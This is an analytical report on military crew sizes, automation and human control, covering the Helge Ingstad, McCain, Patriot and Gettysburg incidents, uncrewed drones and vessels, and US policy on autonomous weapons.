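- The crew aimed to hold a full damage-control exercise every week at sea but did not manage to. They held exercises between 8 in the morning and 8 in the evening, while the collision happened at 4 in the morning, when most of them were asleep.
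- Training ashore included few or no courses on the pumping and steering systems or on the ship's stability when damaged. The navy had moved staff from shore posts into crews in 2016 so that it could sail more ships.

The 137 people aboard were probably enough to close the doors but had not learned how much it mattered, so these findings do not establish that the crew was too small. The criticism is that a lean crew needs more training and stability than an ordinary one, and that the navy cut its costs without providing them. NSIA recommended a risk assessment of the whole lean-crew concept, and the navy planned to add another frigate crew to have more people to draw on.

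In August 2022 another frigate of the class, Thor Heyerdahl, lost propulsion and electrical power at its base after a mooring rope got into its bow thruster. NSIA's *Report on incident with HNoMS Thor Heyerdahl with loss of power supply* (2023) found that the crew again did not meet key requirements of the crewing concept. Some essential people were missing altogether, and neither the crew nor the navy understood how this would affect their response to an emergency. The navy had not done enough to follow up the earlier advice, so the investigators sent their new recommendation to the Ministry of Defence. The second case strengthens the evidence from the first accident, because the same weakness appeared on another ship in very different circumstances.

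### Komsomolets and USS Samuel B. Roberts

Two naval emergencies a year apart show how differently damage control can turn out. The facts and figures here are the commonly cited ones.

The Soviet submarine Komsomolets was large, deep-diving and highly automated. It had 69 people aboard, about half as many as an American Los Angeles-class submarine. On 7 April 1989 a fire started in its aftermost compartment, where one sailor was on watch. A high-pressure air pipe failed and fed the flames, so the gas meant to smother them did not work. The submarine surfaced, but the fire damaged its controls and water entered the hull. It sank about six hours after the fire began. Forty-two people died, most of them in the near-freezing sea while waiting for rescue.

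Soviet investigators and engineers disagreed about the cause. The designers blamed the poor preparation of the crew, which was the submarine's second and had much less experience with it than the first. Naval officers blamed the submarine's design and equipment. The dispute was mainly about training and construction, and a larger crew could also have struggled with a fire that had its own air supply.

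The American frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts hit a mine in the Persian Gulf on 14 April 1988. The explosion broke its keel, flooded the engine room and started fires. The crew, about 215 people by the Navy's figure for the class, fought the fires and flooding for around five hours. They reinforced walls next to the flooded spaces and tied the cracked superstructure together with steel cables. Ten sailors were seriously injured, but nobody died, and the ship eventually returned to service. By most accounts, the captain had trained his crew unusually hard in damage control.

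The larger crew saved its ship, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of crew size. The Roberts was a frigate in warm water with help nearby, while the other vessel was a submarine with a fire in a sealed compartment in the Norwegian Sea. The crews also differed in training. The Roberts case does show how much work people can do after an explosion has disabled much of a ship's machinery.

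### What a smaller or more automated crew would have changed

No investigator tested these accidents with another crew, so everything in this part is inference.

The McCain is the best case to use because the US Navy recorded how its crew fought the damage. The ship had three repair stations, each with a team of about 20 people. Those 60 people would exceed the Littoral Combat Ship's planned core crew of 40 and make up most of its later crew of about 70. Others would still have had to steer, run the engines and treat the wounded. A ship with so few people could not respond as the McCain did and would need a different way to control damage.

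Automation could have done some of the work. The McCain's crew closed valves on a broken firefighting pipe at 6:08, 44 minutes after the collision. Self-closing valves like those tested on the ex-USS Shadwell might have shut much sooner, if they had survived the collision. No automated system aboard could have rescued the two sailors trapped in their bunks. Their shipmates used an axe, a crowbar and a pulley to clear the wreckage, and freed the second sailor after about an hour.

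A smaller crew would also have put fewer people in danger. The ten sailors who died on the McCain were all in one sleeping compartment below the waterline, which probably flooded in less than a minute. No repair team could have reached them in time. With half as many sailors and the same layout, perhaps half as many would have been in those bunks. On the Komsomolets, fewer people aboard would have meant fewer in the cold water and more room on the life rafts, though a smaller crew might also have lost the vessel sooner.

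The same number of casualties removes a larger share of a small crew. On the McCain, ten sailors died and five were severely injured, leaving 15 fewer people to help save the ship. That was 5 percent of a crew of 300, but would have been over 20 percent of a crew of 70.

On the Roberts, a crew of 70 would probably have struggled to fight fires, reinforce walls and pass equipment by hand for five hours without relief. A ship built for 70 people would have had more pumps and fixed sprays, but a mine can destroy those too. On the Helge Ingstad, remote-controlled doors might have saved the ship despite the crew's limited training. The crew would still have had to order the doors closed, and they did not use the closure settings they already had.

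### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Weapons crews have to decide even faster than a ship's bridge team. The Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects. In one mode, it recommends targets to the operators, who decide whether to fire (a human in the loop). In another, it fires automatically unless they stop it (a human on the loop).

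During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the classification rules were too broad. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. They had learned mainly to recognise generic threats and had little training in spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had no direct access to headquarters' wider picture of the airspace. The board also thought that the equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed.

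On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. In the usual account, the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The operators changed the launchers from standby to ready while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired without a further decision from them.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving them more oversight and control. These shootdowns are this section's strongest evidence of automation bias, but the term only partly fits the Tornado case, because the Patriot crew had little evidence to check the computer's label against.

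Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, and Patriots engaged nine. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each missile engaged. At a hypothetical error rate of one sortie in 10,000, the software would still have mistaken about four aircraft for missiles. When real attacks are rare, a system that almost always identifies aircraft correctly can still produce a dangerous share of false alarms. Training against simulated attacks can therefore mislead operators, because most of what they see in it is hostile.

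Three soldiers usually work in the Patriot's control station, and investigators did not blame the size of the crew. A fourth person looking at the same screen would have seen the same wrong label. Information from another radar, or from a headquarters that knew where friendly aircraft were, would probably have helped more.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a returning US Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. The ship had been defending against attacks by the Houthi movement in Yemen.

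The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. He understood the situation poorly, his team did not help him correct his understanding, and the ship had trained too little with the rest of the carrier group. Accounts of the investigation also describe faults in the equipment that identified and tracked friendly aircraft.

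This case provides only a little evidence about reliance on automation. The crew's picture of the air came from electronic systems and was unreliable, but the main findings are that people failed to use or share other information, not that the captain deferred to a computer's recommendation. The case is better evidence about human approval as a safeguard, because a person had to authorise the shots and did so in error. It provides little evidence about small crews, since a cruiser has several hundred people and a fully staffed combat centre.

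### What accident files leave out

Accident files contain almost no uneventful voyages, so they cannot show how often small crews or automated systems fail. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, more than 83,700 ships of over 300 gross tons passed through the Singapore Strait in 2016, or nearly 230 a day. Many were merchant ships with small crews. The tankers that collided with the McCain and the Helge Ingstad each had 24 people aboard, and similar merchant ships routinely make such passages without an accident or an investigation.

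Comparing the safety of highly automated and conventional warships requires their hours at sea as well as their collision counts. Suppose the automated ships had ten collisions in a decade over a million hours at sea, and the conventional ships had five over 250,000 hours. The automated ships would have had twice as many collisions but half the collision rate, at one per 100,000 hours compared with two. Even this comparison would be fair only if both groups had sailed in similar waters with similarly trained crews.

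The public files are also incomplete. The US Navy carried out three investigations of each of its 2017 collisions and kept two of the three legally privileged, to protect the government in lawsuits. Norway classified some appendices on the Helge Ingstad. Information about crewing and damage control is useful to an enemy, so the missing pages may be the most relevant to crew size.

Accidents that automation prevented are even harder to find. On the Norwegian frigates, a standby system is supposed to start when the main one fails. If it does, the crew may log an alarm and carry on. There may also be no report when an autopilot holds a steady course past a reef while a tired officer loses concentration. Navies could learn more about these cases by recording near misses and automatic interventions, along with each ship's hours at sea and the number of people on watch.

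## Vessels and aircraft operated from elsewhere

Armed forces can remove the whole crew from a vessel or aircraft and operate it from elsewhere. An accident then cannot kill anyone aboard, but a broken pump stays broken until the craft reaches someone who can fix it. Much of the work moves to people on land or on other ships. Staffing records show fairly well how many people support a remotely piloted aircraft. Evidence on uncrewed vessels comes mostly from news reports and manufacturers, and it is much weaker on how often the vessels fail and how much they do without help.

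### How remote operation works

*Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) lists the parts of a remotely operated aircraft system: the aircraft and its sensors, the equipment that launches and recovers it, a control station, and a terminal that carries signals between them. An uncrewed vessel has much the same parts.

A computer aboard does the moment-to-moment steering. On an aircraft, an autopilot holds the course and height. A vessel also needs radar or cameras to detect other ships, and software to plan a path around them. The operator can steer by hand, set a series of points for the craft to follow, or assign a task such as patrolling an area and let the software choose the route. The same boat may therefore need constant steering from its operator in a harbour and very little on the open sea.

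A control station can use a direct radio link while the craft is within sight, but it usually needs a satellite once the craft is beyond the horizon. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* describes a station that serves as the cockpit for two armed surveillance aircraft, the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. A crew near the runway handles take-off, then a second crew, often on a different continent, takes over by satellite. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the distant crew flies the aircraft back to base at the end of the mission and hands it to the local crew for landing.

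The main reason for having two crews is delay. Many communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a picture from the aircraft travels at least 72,000 kilometres to reach the pilot, which takes 0.24 seconds. The pilot's response takes as long to get back. Processing the signals adds more, and commonly cited totals exceed a second. This delay hardly matters when an aircraft is circling at high altitude, but it makes landing by hand dangerous. Automatic landing avoids the problem, and the Air Force has begun to use it to reduce the crews near the runway. Delay is less of a problem for boats, since at 15 knots a boat moves only about 8 metres in a second.

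### What the craft does after a lost link

When a craft loses communication with its operators, known as a lost link, it follows instructions they loaded beforehand. An MQ-9 typically flies a stored route to a safe area and circles there while its crew tries to reconnect. If the satellite link stays down, the crew near the runway may be able to take over by direct radio. The operators have to keep the stored route up to date during the flight, because a route that was safe at take-off may later cross a storm or another aircraft's path.

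A vessel can return to a set point or carry on with its task, and it has the extra option of stopping, but none of these is always safe. A stationary boat is an obstacle in a shipping lane, and a moving one depends entirely on its own software to avoid collisions. If the vessel is armed, the rules on weapon release determine whether it may finish an attack.

Stored instructions help only if the craft can still follow them. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan. When the aircraft kept heading towards the border, an American fighter shot it down.

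Links also fail without enemy action. On 24 July 2025 the Starlink satellite network went down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian commanders reported losing drone video along the front. A fault in a shared network can cut off many craft at once. This is harder to handle than one lost link because all their operators need help at the same time.

### The people behind one MQ-9 patrol

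The Air Force counts remotely piloted aircraft by the combat air patrol, which keeps an aircraft over an area around the clock and so needs several aircraft and several shifts of people. The Guardian's graphic *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) gives staffing figures that add up to 212 people for a 24-hour patrol with four aircraft. The graphic does not name the type of aircraft, but the arrangement matches the one used for the Predator and Reaper.

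| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Analysing video and intercepted signals | 42 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |

*Apples and Oranges*, an older article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts the number at about 170 for a Predator or Reaper patrol. By either count, pilots and sensor operators are a small minority. The article gives about 260 people for a patrol by the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a larger aircraft that flies higher. Roughly 160 of them analyse images, which leaves about 100 for all other work.

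Ten of the 14 pilots appear to work at the distant control station. If only one of them flies at a time, each averages about 17 hours a week at the controls. By the US Navy's figures, only five people are needed to fill a round-the-clock post on land. Training and planning may explain part of the difference. The patrol also sometimes needs two crews at once, because a replacement aircraft has to arrive before the first one leaves.

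Comparing these 212 people with the two or three aboard a small crewed aircraft would be misleading, because a crewed patrol would also need mechanics, commanders, relief pilots and people to study the video. The figures show where people work, but not how many jobs remote operation created or eliminated. A fair test would compare the total staff of crewed and uncrewed patrols that cover the same area for the same number of hours.

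At 170 people per patrol, the 60 daily patrols around 2016 implied a workforce of about 10,000. These people came from more than 30 Air Force career fields, including weather forecasting, according to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*. In 2019 the Air Force had 919 sensor operators for 1,277 positions, a shortage of 28 percent, up from 10 percent in 2016, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn’t have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020). The number of operators had barely changed, so almost all of the increase in the shortage came from new positions.

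The training unit was also short of instructors, and GAO found that officials had temporarily shortened the course to cope. Remote crews can therefore face the same long hours and limited training as a ship's crew, even though they are far from the fighting.

Remote operation allows different people to handle takeoff, the flight to the area, watching a target and perhaps firing a weapon. Aboard an aircraft, the same pilot has to do all of these. Norton calculated that the Air Force could save about $26 million over its five-year budget plan by using some civilians for launch and recovery, and another $68 million by using civilians in the United States for work such as flying aircraft to and from their patrol areas. The savings come from lower employment costs per person rather than a smaller workforce.

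The US Navy faces similar demands as it buys uncrewed vessels. In September 2026 it opened a centre in Virginia to train sailors to use them. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, wrote in a message that "a prototype is not combat power" (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*). He said the Navy also needed trained sailors, networks, maintenance and clear lines of command.

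### The US plan for 83 uncrewed vessels

The US Navy's shipbuilding plan of May 2026 was the first to include uncrewed vessels in its fleet projections. By fiscal 2031 the Navy wants 299 crewed warships, 68 auxiliary ships and 83 uncrewed vessels, according to Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy’s 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026). Uncrewed vessels would make up 18 percent of the 450 total.

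The Navy plans to buy 63 uncrewed vessels over five years, 47 of them medium surface vessels and 16 large undersea craft. To reach 83, it would need all 63 to arrive by 2031, plus about 20 from earlier purchases. The fiscal 2027 request includes 34 crewed ships but only five uncrewed vessels, so most of the growth depends on later budgets.

The count of 83 probably leaves out small boats. Shephard's *We must end the mentality of ever larger platforms* (2026) mentions reported American plans to field thousands of uncrewed surface vessels in the Indo-Pacific. Totals that mix 7-metre boats with 40-metre ships are a poor measure of how much work the uncrewed fleet can do.

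Matthew Shortal, a senior official at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, thinks the Navy is moving too slowly. He told a congressional commission that the split between crewed and uncrewed was "96-4", apparently referring to money. He also said the Navy should cancel some crewed programmes, but Military Times reports that he did not specify which ones. His unit helped finance the Corsair, one of the boats he cited as a success, so he was partly defending his own programme.

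### The Corsair's rescue and attack

The Corsair is a 7.3-metre boat built by the American company Saronic. It can carry about 450 kilograms and has a range of 1,000 nautical miles. Task Force 59, the US Navy's unit for uncrewed systems in the Middle East, began fielding it there in late March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *From patrol to rescue*.

On 9 June an American Apache helicopter went down near Oman at about 3 a.m. local time. President Trump said Iran had shot it down, while US Central Command gave no cause. A Corsair drone boat reached the two pilots and took them to another place on the water, where a helicopter lifted them off. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) cites a military spokesman who said commanders chose the boat because it was nearby and able to do the job. The rescue took about two hours.

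The Corsair can navigate by itself or under remote supervision, according to gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue*. The military has not said which mode the boat used, so the rescue shows that an uncrewed boat can collect survivors but does not establish that it can find them and plan a rescue without an operator. The pilots also climbed aboard themselves, and an uncrewed boat would have had much more trouble recovering an unconscious person.

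On 12 July three Corsair unmanned boats carrying explosives hit a pier at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. Central Command called the attack successful, but its video ends before the damage is visible, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026). The article suggests that the use of boats in daylight means the harbour was already poorly defended after weeks of air strikes. If so, the attack gives little evidence of how the boats would perform against a well-defended port.

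New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) reports that the boats approached from different directions "under autonomous control", but the Central Command statement it quotes does not mention this. Based on what Central Command has published, the boats may have steered themselves along routes people had chosen, or people may have guided them for some or all of the way.

### The Seahawk and Singapore's patrol boats

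In October 2026 the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that an aircraft carrier group had deployed with a large uncrewed surface vessel for the first time. The group, led by USS Theodore Roosevelt, was heading for the Middle East. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) cites an unnamed source who identified the vessel as the Seahawk, a 42-metre prototype built by Leidos. The Navy had shown the Seahawk practising refuelling with a destroyer the month before, which supports the identification.

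The Seahawk can plan a route, detect obstacles and avoid other ships, while people elsewhere monitor it and can step in. Leidos claims in Berliner Zeitung's *Seahawk* that it can also keep navigating for a time without satellite positioning. The carrier's own sailors operated it during a large exercise near Hawaii earlier in the year. There are no published records of how often they intervened during the exercise or the deployment. Leidos delivered the vessel without weapons in 2021, and nobody has confirmed that it is armed, though Cao invited his audience to imagine "more guns out there".

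Singapore uses uncrewed boats for more routine work. Since early 2025 its navy has patrolled the crowded waters around the Singapore Strait with boats about 17 metres long. Reportedly, software on each boat detects and avoids other vessels, while two people at a control centre supervise the boat, operate its equipment and hail suspicious vessels. This division of labour is clearer than in the American cases. Filling both posts around the clock would take about ten people. That is fewer than the crew of a conventional patrol ship, but an uncrewed boat cannot send a team aboard another vessel as a patrol ship can.

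### Keeping machinery running with nobody aboard

On a crewed ship, sailors change filters, tighten leaking joints and restart tripped generators. An uncrewed vessel needs machinery that can run for weeks without this attention, or spare machinery that can take over.

In a law for fiscal 2021, Congress required engines to run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without repair or maintenance before the Navy could start developing large uncrewed surface vessels. Six teams passed, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024). The last test took place on land in Utah between 19 June and 5 September 2024. That period of about 78 days was long enough for preparation and a 30-day run, but also for a failed first attempt.

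In December 2025 Congress replaced this rule with a new one, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). Every contract to design or build medium or large uncrewed surface vessels must now include a 720-hour demonstration without maintenance on the propulsion or electrical systems. The Navy cannot accept the vessels until it certifies that the demonstration succeeded. Before then, it can make financing payments of no more than 80 percent, or 90 percent to a small business. The test can still take place on land, where the machinery does not roll in heavy seas or take in salt water, and it does not have to include steering, radar or navigation software.

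To see how demanding 720 hours is, suppose breakdowns are equally likely at any hour. The chance of running without one is then:

chance of no failure = e^(−hours ÷ mean hours between failures)

Machinery that averages 1,000 hours between failures has only a 49 percent chance of lasting a 720-hour voyage (e^(−0.72), where e is about 2.718). For a 95 percent chance, the average would have to be about 14,000 hours, or more than a year and a half of continuous running.

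The six successful tests fall well short of proving an average of 14,000 hours between failures. If each engine had only a 61 percent chance of passing, all six would still pass about one time in 20. A 61 percent chance corresponds to an average of roughly 1,450 hours between failures, so the tests are compatible with an average about a tenth of 14,000 hours. The tests also covered several different engines, so they are weaker evidence for any one model.

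A vessel has many systems that must all keep working. If five of them each had a 95 percent chance of lasting the month, the chance of all five lasting would be 77 percent. Spares help a great deal. If a vessel had two engines, each with a 49 percent chance of lasting the month, and could manage on one, the chance of at least one lasting would be 74 percent. This assumes that the engines fail independently, but a shared problem such as dirty fuel could stop both.

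A constant failure rate is also a simplification. New machinery often fails early because of faults in assembly, and old machinery fails more often as it wears out. Filters clog gradually, so an engine that runs well for 30 days may not run for 60.

A Leidos executive said every system on the Seahawk could run for months without maintenance, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. This was the manufacturer's design goal, not a test result. The goal is easier to meet when the vessel travels with a carrier group, which can refuel it and perhaps send people across to repair it.

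The Navy can also deal with breakdowns by using optionally crewed vessels and putting engineers aboard for difficult voyages. But Congress has ruled out optional crewing for the first batch of a new class, the Modular Attack Surface Craft. Before the Navy can order construction, it must certify that the design has no systems to support people. A repair team would find it harder to stay aboard without bunks or a galley.

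### Accidents in tests and in service

Uncrewed boats were involved in two accidents during US Navy tests in 2025. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled off California and another had hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the crewed boat towing it, whose captain had to be rescued from the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to a mix of software faults and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software that controlled them.

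In a later test by Saronic, eight Corsairs travelled more than 4,500 nautical miles in total, partly without communications. Even if nothing went wrong, that distance is too short to show that accidents are rare. Boats that averaged one accident every 1,500 nautical miles would travel 4,500 without one about 5 percent of the time.

Military aircraft have better records. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that over the previous five years the Reaper drone had about 3.2 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, the F-16 fighter about 2.0 and the F-15 fighter about 1.5. Serious accidents here are those that destroy the aircraft, kill or permanently disable someone, or do at least $2 million of damage.

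The gap between the Reaper's and the F-16's accident rates is wider per flight than per hour. If a Reaper flight lasts 20 hours and an F-16 flight lasts two, the hourly rates imply 0.64 serious accidents per 1,000 Reaper flights and 0.04 per 1,000 F-16 flights. The Reaper's rate is therefore 16 times as high per flight, compared with 1.6 times as high per hour. The hourly rate is more relevant for a continuous patrol, because the purpose is to keep an aircraft in the air. Neither measure isolates the effect of having no pilot aboard, since a Reaper is also slower and cheaper than a fighter and has fewer backup systems.

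### Jamming, capture and the loss of the controlling ship

An enemy can break the link between a craft and its remote operator by jamming it, or drowning the signal in radio noise. Jamming can also block satellite navigation, and false navigation signals can lead a craft off course. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone largely intact. Iran said it had taken control of the aircraft electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. The cause of such a loss can be hard to find when nobody was aboard.

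Armed forces can protect a craft from jamming by making it less dependent on its communications link. The Seahawk has backup communications, and Saronic tested the Corsair with its communications cut off. But a craft that can work longer without a link also makes more decisions without human supervision.

An enemy can capture an uncrewed vessel simply by attaching a rope. In August 2022 an Iranian ship in the Persian Gulf began towing an American Saildrone, a small uncrewed sailing vessel with cameras. It released the Saildrone after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Days later an Iranian frigate lifted two more out of the Red Sea and returned them the next day. A crew could have refused a tow line or destroyed secret equipment. But Iran had no prisoners to bargain with, and the United States could respond calmly.

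The enemy can also attack the ship that controls the uncrewed vessels. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026) raises this problem for the Roosevelt group. Another ship might take over, but it would need compatible equipment, the right access codes and trained people with time to spare. Based on the formula for how many craft one person can supervise, operators who are already busy probably could not take on several more. A station on land could take over by satellite if the link survived. Otherwise the vessels would follow their lost-link instructions, perhaps thousands of miles from a friendly port.

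This problem is likely to grow if navies follow *The Surface Navy in an AI World*, in which Wirtz argues that the US Navy should design its next frigate mainly as a place where people can direct uncrewed vessels and apply their judgement on the spot. The uncrewed vessels would carry much of the firepower. Keeping people nearby shortens the link and makes jamming harder, but it also gives the enemy a good reason to attack the frigate first.

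### The lives not put at risk

The strongest argument for uncrewed craft is that they can be lost without anyone aboard being killed or captured. Over six weeks in March and April 2025, Yemen's Houthi movement shot down seven Reaper drones, worth over $200 million in total, according to the Associated Press. No American aviator died or was captured. If each aircraft had carried a pilot and a sensor operator, 14 people would have been aboard.

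The Reapers did not necessarily save 14 lives, because some of the aviators would have ejected safely, and commanders might have sent crewed aircraft less often or kept them farther from Houthi missiles. Remote operation probably leads commanders to accept more equipment losses and attempt missions they would otherwise refuse. This is a benefit when the mission is worthwhile, but it makes any count of lives saved very uncertain.

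The case for uncrewed craft is clearer when the job had to be done anyway. The two Apache pilots needed rescuing, and sending the Corsair spared a second helicopter crew from flying into an area exposed to Iranian fire. The US Navy also used uncrewed underwater craft to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Cao said the Navy could not have cleared mines in contested waters without them. He was promoting such systems, but a crewed minehunter has to take its sailors close to the mines, which here would also have put them within range of Iranian weapons.

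Uncrewed craft still put people nearby at risk, including the sailors who tow, refuel or board them for repairs, and anyone in their path when the software fails. An assessment of their benefits should therefore count injuries to support crews and bystanders as well as the number of people no longer needed aboard.

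## Rules and design choices that keep people in control

Most rules on human control of military automation apply only to weapons, and few of them are law. The main American one is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy whose current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. A gun that fires automatically can therefore comply if the people who switch it on understand what it will shoot at, where and for how long.

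### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank them and choose when to fire. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if an operator can watch and stop it (a human on the loop).

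Choosing a particular formation of tanks counts as selecting a target, but choosing only a model of tank does not. A missile that attacks any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous, even though a person launched it.

Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops use it, the weapon needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Among other things, they check that the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended, and that it stops or asks for instructions if it can't. Lawyers also have to review it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires new approval. In cases of urgent military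 need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

The testing duties apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must retest the software after changes, and the service that owns the weapon must keep monitoring it for new risks. The controls must clearly show what the system is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an "acceptable" level while still completing the mission, which is less strict than requiring the lowest possible level.

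Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is in practice. According to a 2019 report to Congress cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through it, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The review may have discouraged risky proposals, or most weapons may have been exempt. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the 2023 revision added no major limits but made a vague process workable, with a flowchart and a working group to advise on it.

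### The exemption for defending ships and bases

Operator-supervised weapons do not need the senior review if they defend a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, or a base with people on it, against very fast or very numerous attacks. They may select objects such as missiles as targets, but not people. The testing requirements, the legal review and the standard of human judgment still apply.

Defensive systems may be allowed to fire without a person approving each shot because a crew that had to approve every shot against a dozen incoming missiles might die before it finished. But this kind of defence can also endanger people in friendly aircraft, as it did in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

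A similar exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels and aircraft. But if a drone boat loses contact, nobody can stop its gun, so the gun no longer appears to meet the definition of operator-supervised. A navy that wanted the boat to keep defending itself without contact would probably need the senior approval.

### What changed in 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI memorandum of 9 January 2026 set the aim of an "AI-first" force, in a passage quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). It also gave the Pentagon's digital and AI office authority to make data available across the department, according to CSET. Neither provision changes who may approve a weapon, but easier access to data is likely to spread decision-support software.

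The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, which made the update due by 3 September. It is unclear from public reports whether the Pentagon has issued it. If it has not, the 2023 text still applies.

President Trump's memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", defined as allowing people to monitor a system and correct it when needed. That definition fits a human on the loop better than a human in the loop. Trump also criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations in the memorandum, so a new directive may well require a less demanding review.

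In April, the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets but did not announce the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published its account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance describes a human in the loop as current practice and "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as a future development. According to the guidance, the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

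Approvals are also getting faster. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that a Pentagon memorandum on anti-drone weapons generally allows 10 days for legal reviews. The memorandum requires officials to treat delay as a risk and to explain refusals, but not approvals, in writing. In September, Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare, which National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says is planned for October 2027.

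### How a ship's weapons move between firing modes

A ship's crew can change how much its defensive weapons do without human approval. The exact procedures are secret, and the names differ between systems. The table simplifies public accounts of two American systems: Aegis, which links the radars and missiles of cruisers and destroyers, and Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar.

| Mode | What the system does | What a person does | What the crew can still stop |
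|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Chooses the target and the weapon, then fires | Every shot, since nothing fires without an order |
| Approval-based | Also ranks the threats and prepares a shot | Approves or refuses each shot | Every shot, by refusing |
| Automatic | Also fires at whatever meets conditions the crew has set | Sets the conditions, switches the mode on and watches | Later shots, by ordering a halt or changing mode, but perhaps not the first |

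The conditions for automatic fire can include an object's speed, height, direction and response to an identification signal. A captain might allow automatic fire only at fast, low objects coming from the north, and require human approval to fire at anything else. When the danger passes, the crew switches automatic fire off. Once a missile has left the ship, the crew can sometimes stop it, for example by turning off the radar beam that guides it.

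How much a supervisor can stop depends on the time available. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 92 seconds. That is enough time for a trained crew to approve one shot, but probably not twelve. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile, according to US officials quoted by CNN. At the same speed, that missile would have been about five seconds away.

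In those five seconds, a supervisor can do little except let the gun fire. The crew makes most of its decisions earlier, when it sets the conditions and judges that the danger justifies automatic fire. This is a reasonable argument for the Pentagon's flexible standard. Deciding in advance also means that a mistake in the conditions can kill someone before anybody notices.

Requiring human approval has its own risks, because the person who approves firing can make the error, as on USS Gettysburg in 2024. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target for the ship's Phalanx gun. Both aviators survived. By the usual account, an officer gave the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's reach.

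### British and Chinese policy

Britain's standard is close to the American one. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It did not promise that a person would approve each shot. Royal Navy ships, like American ones, carry Phalanx guns.

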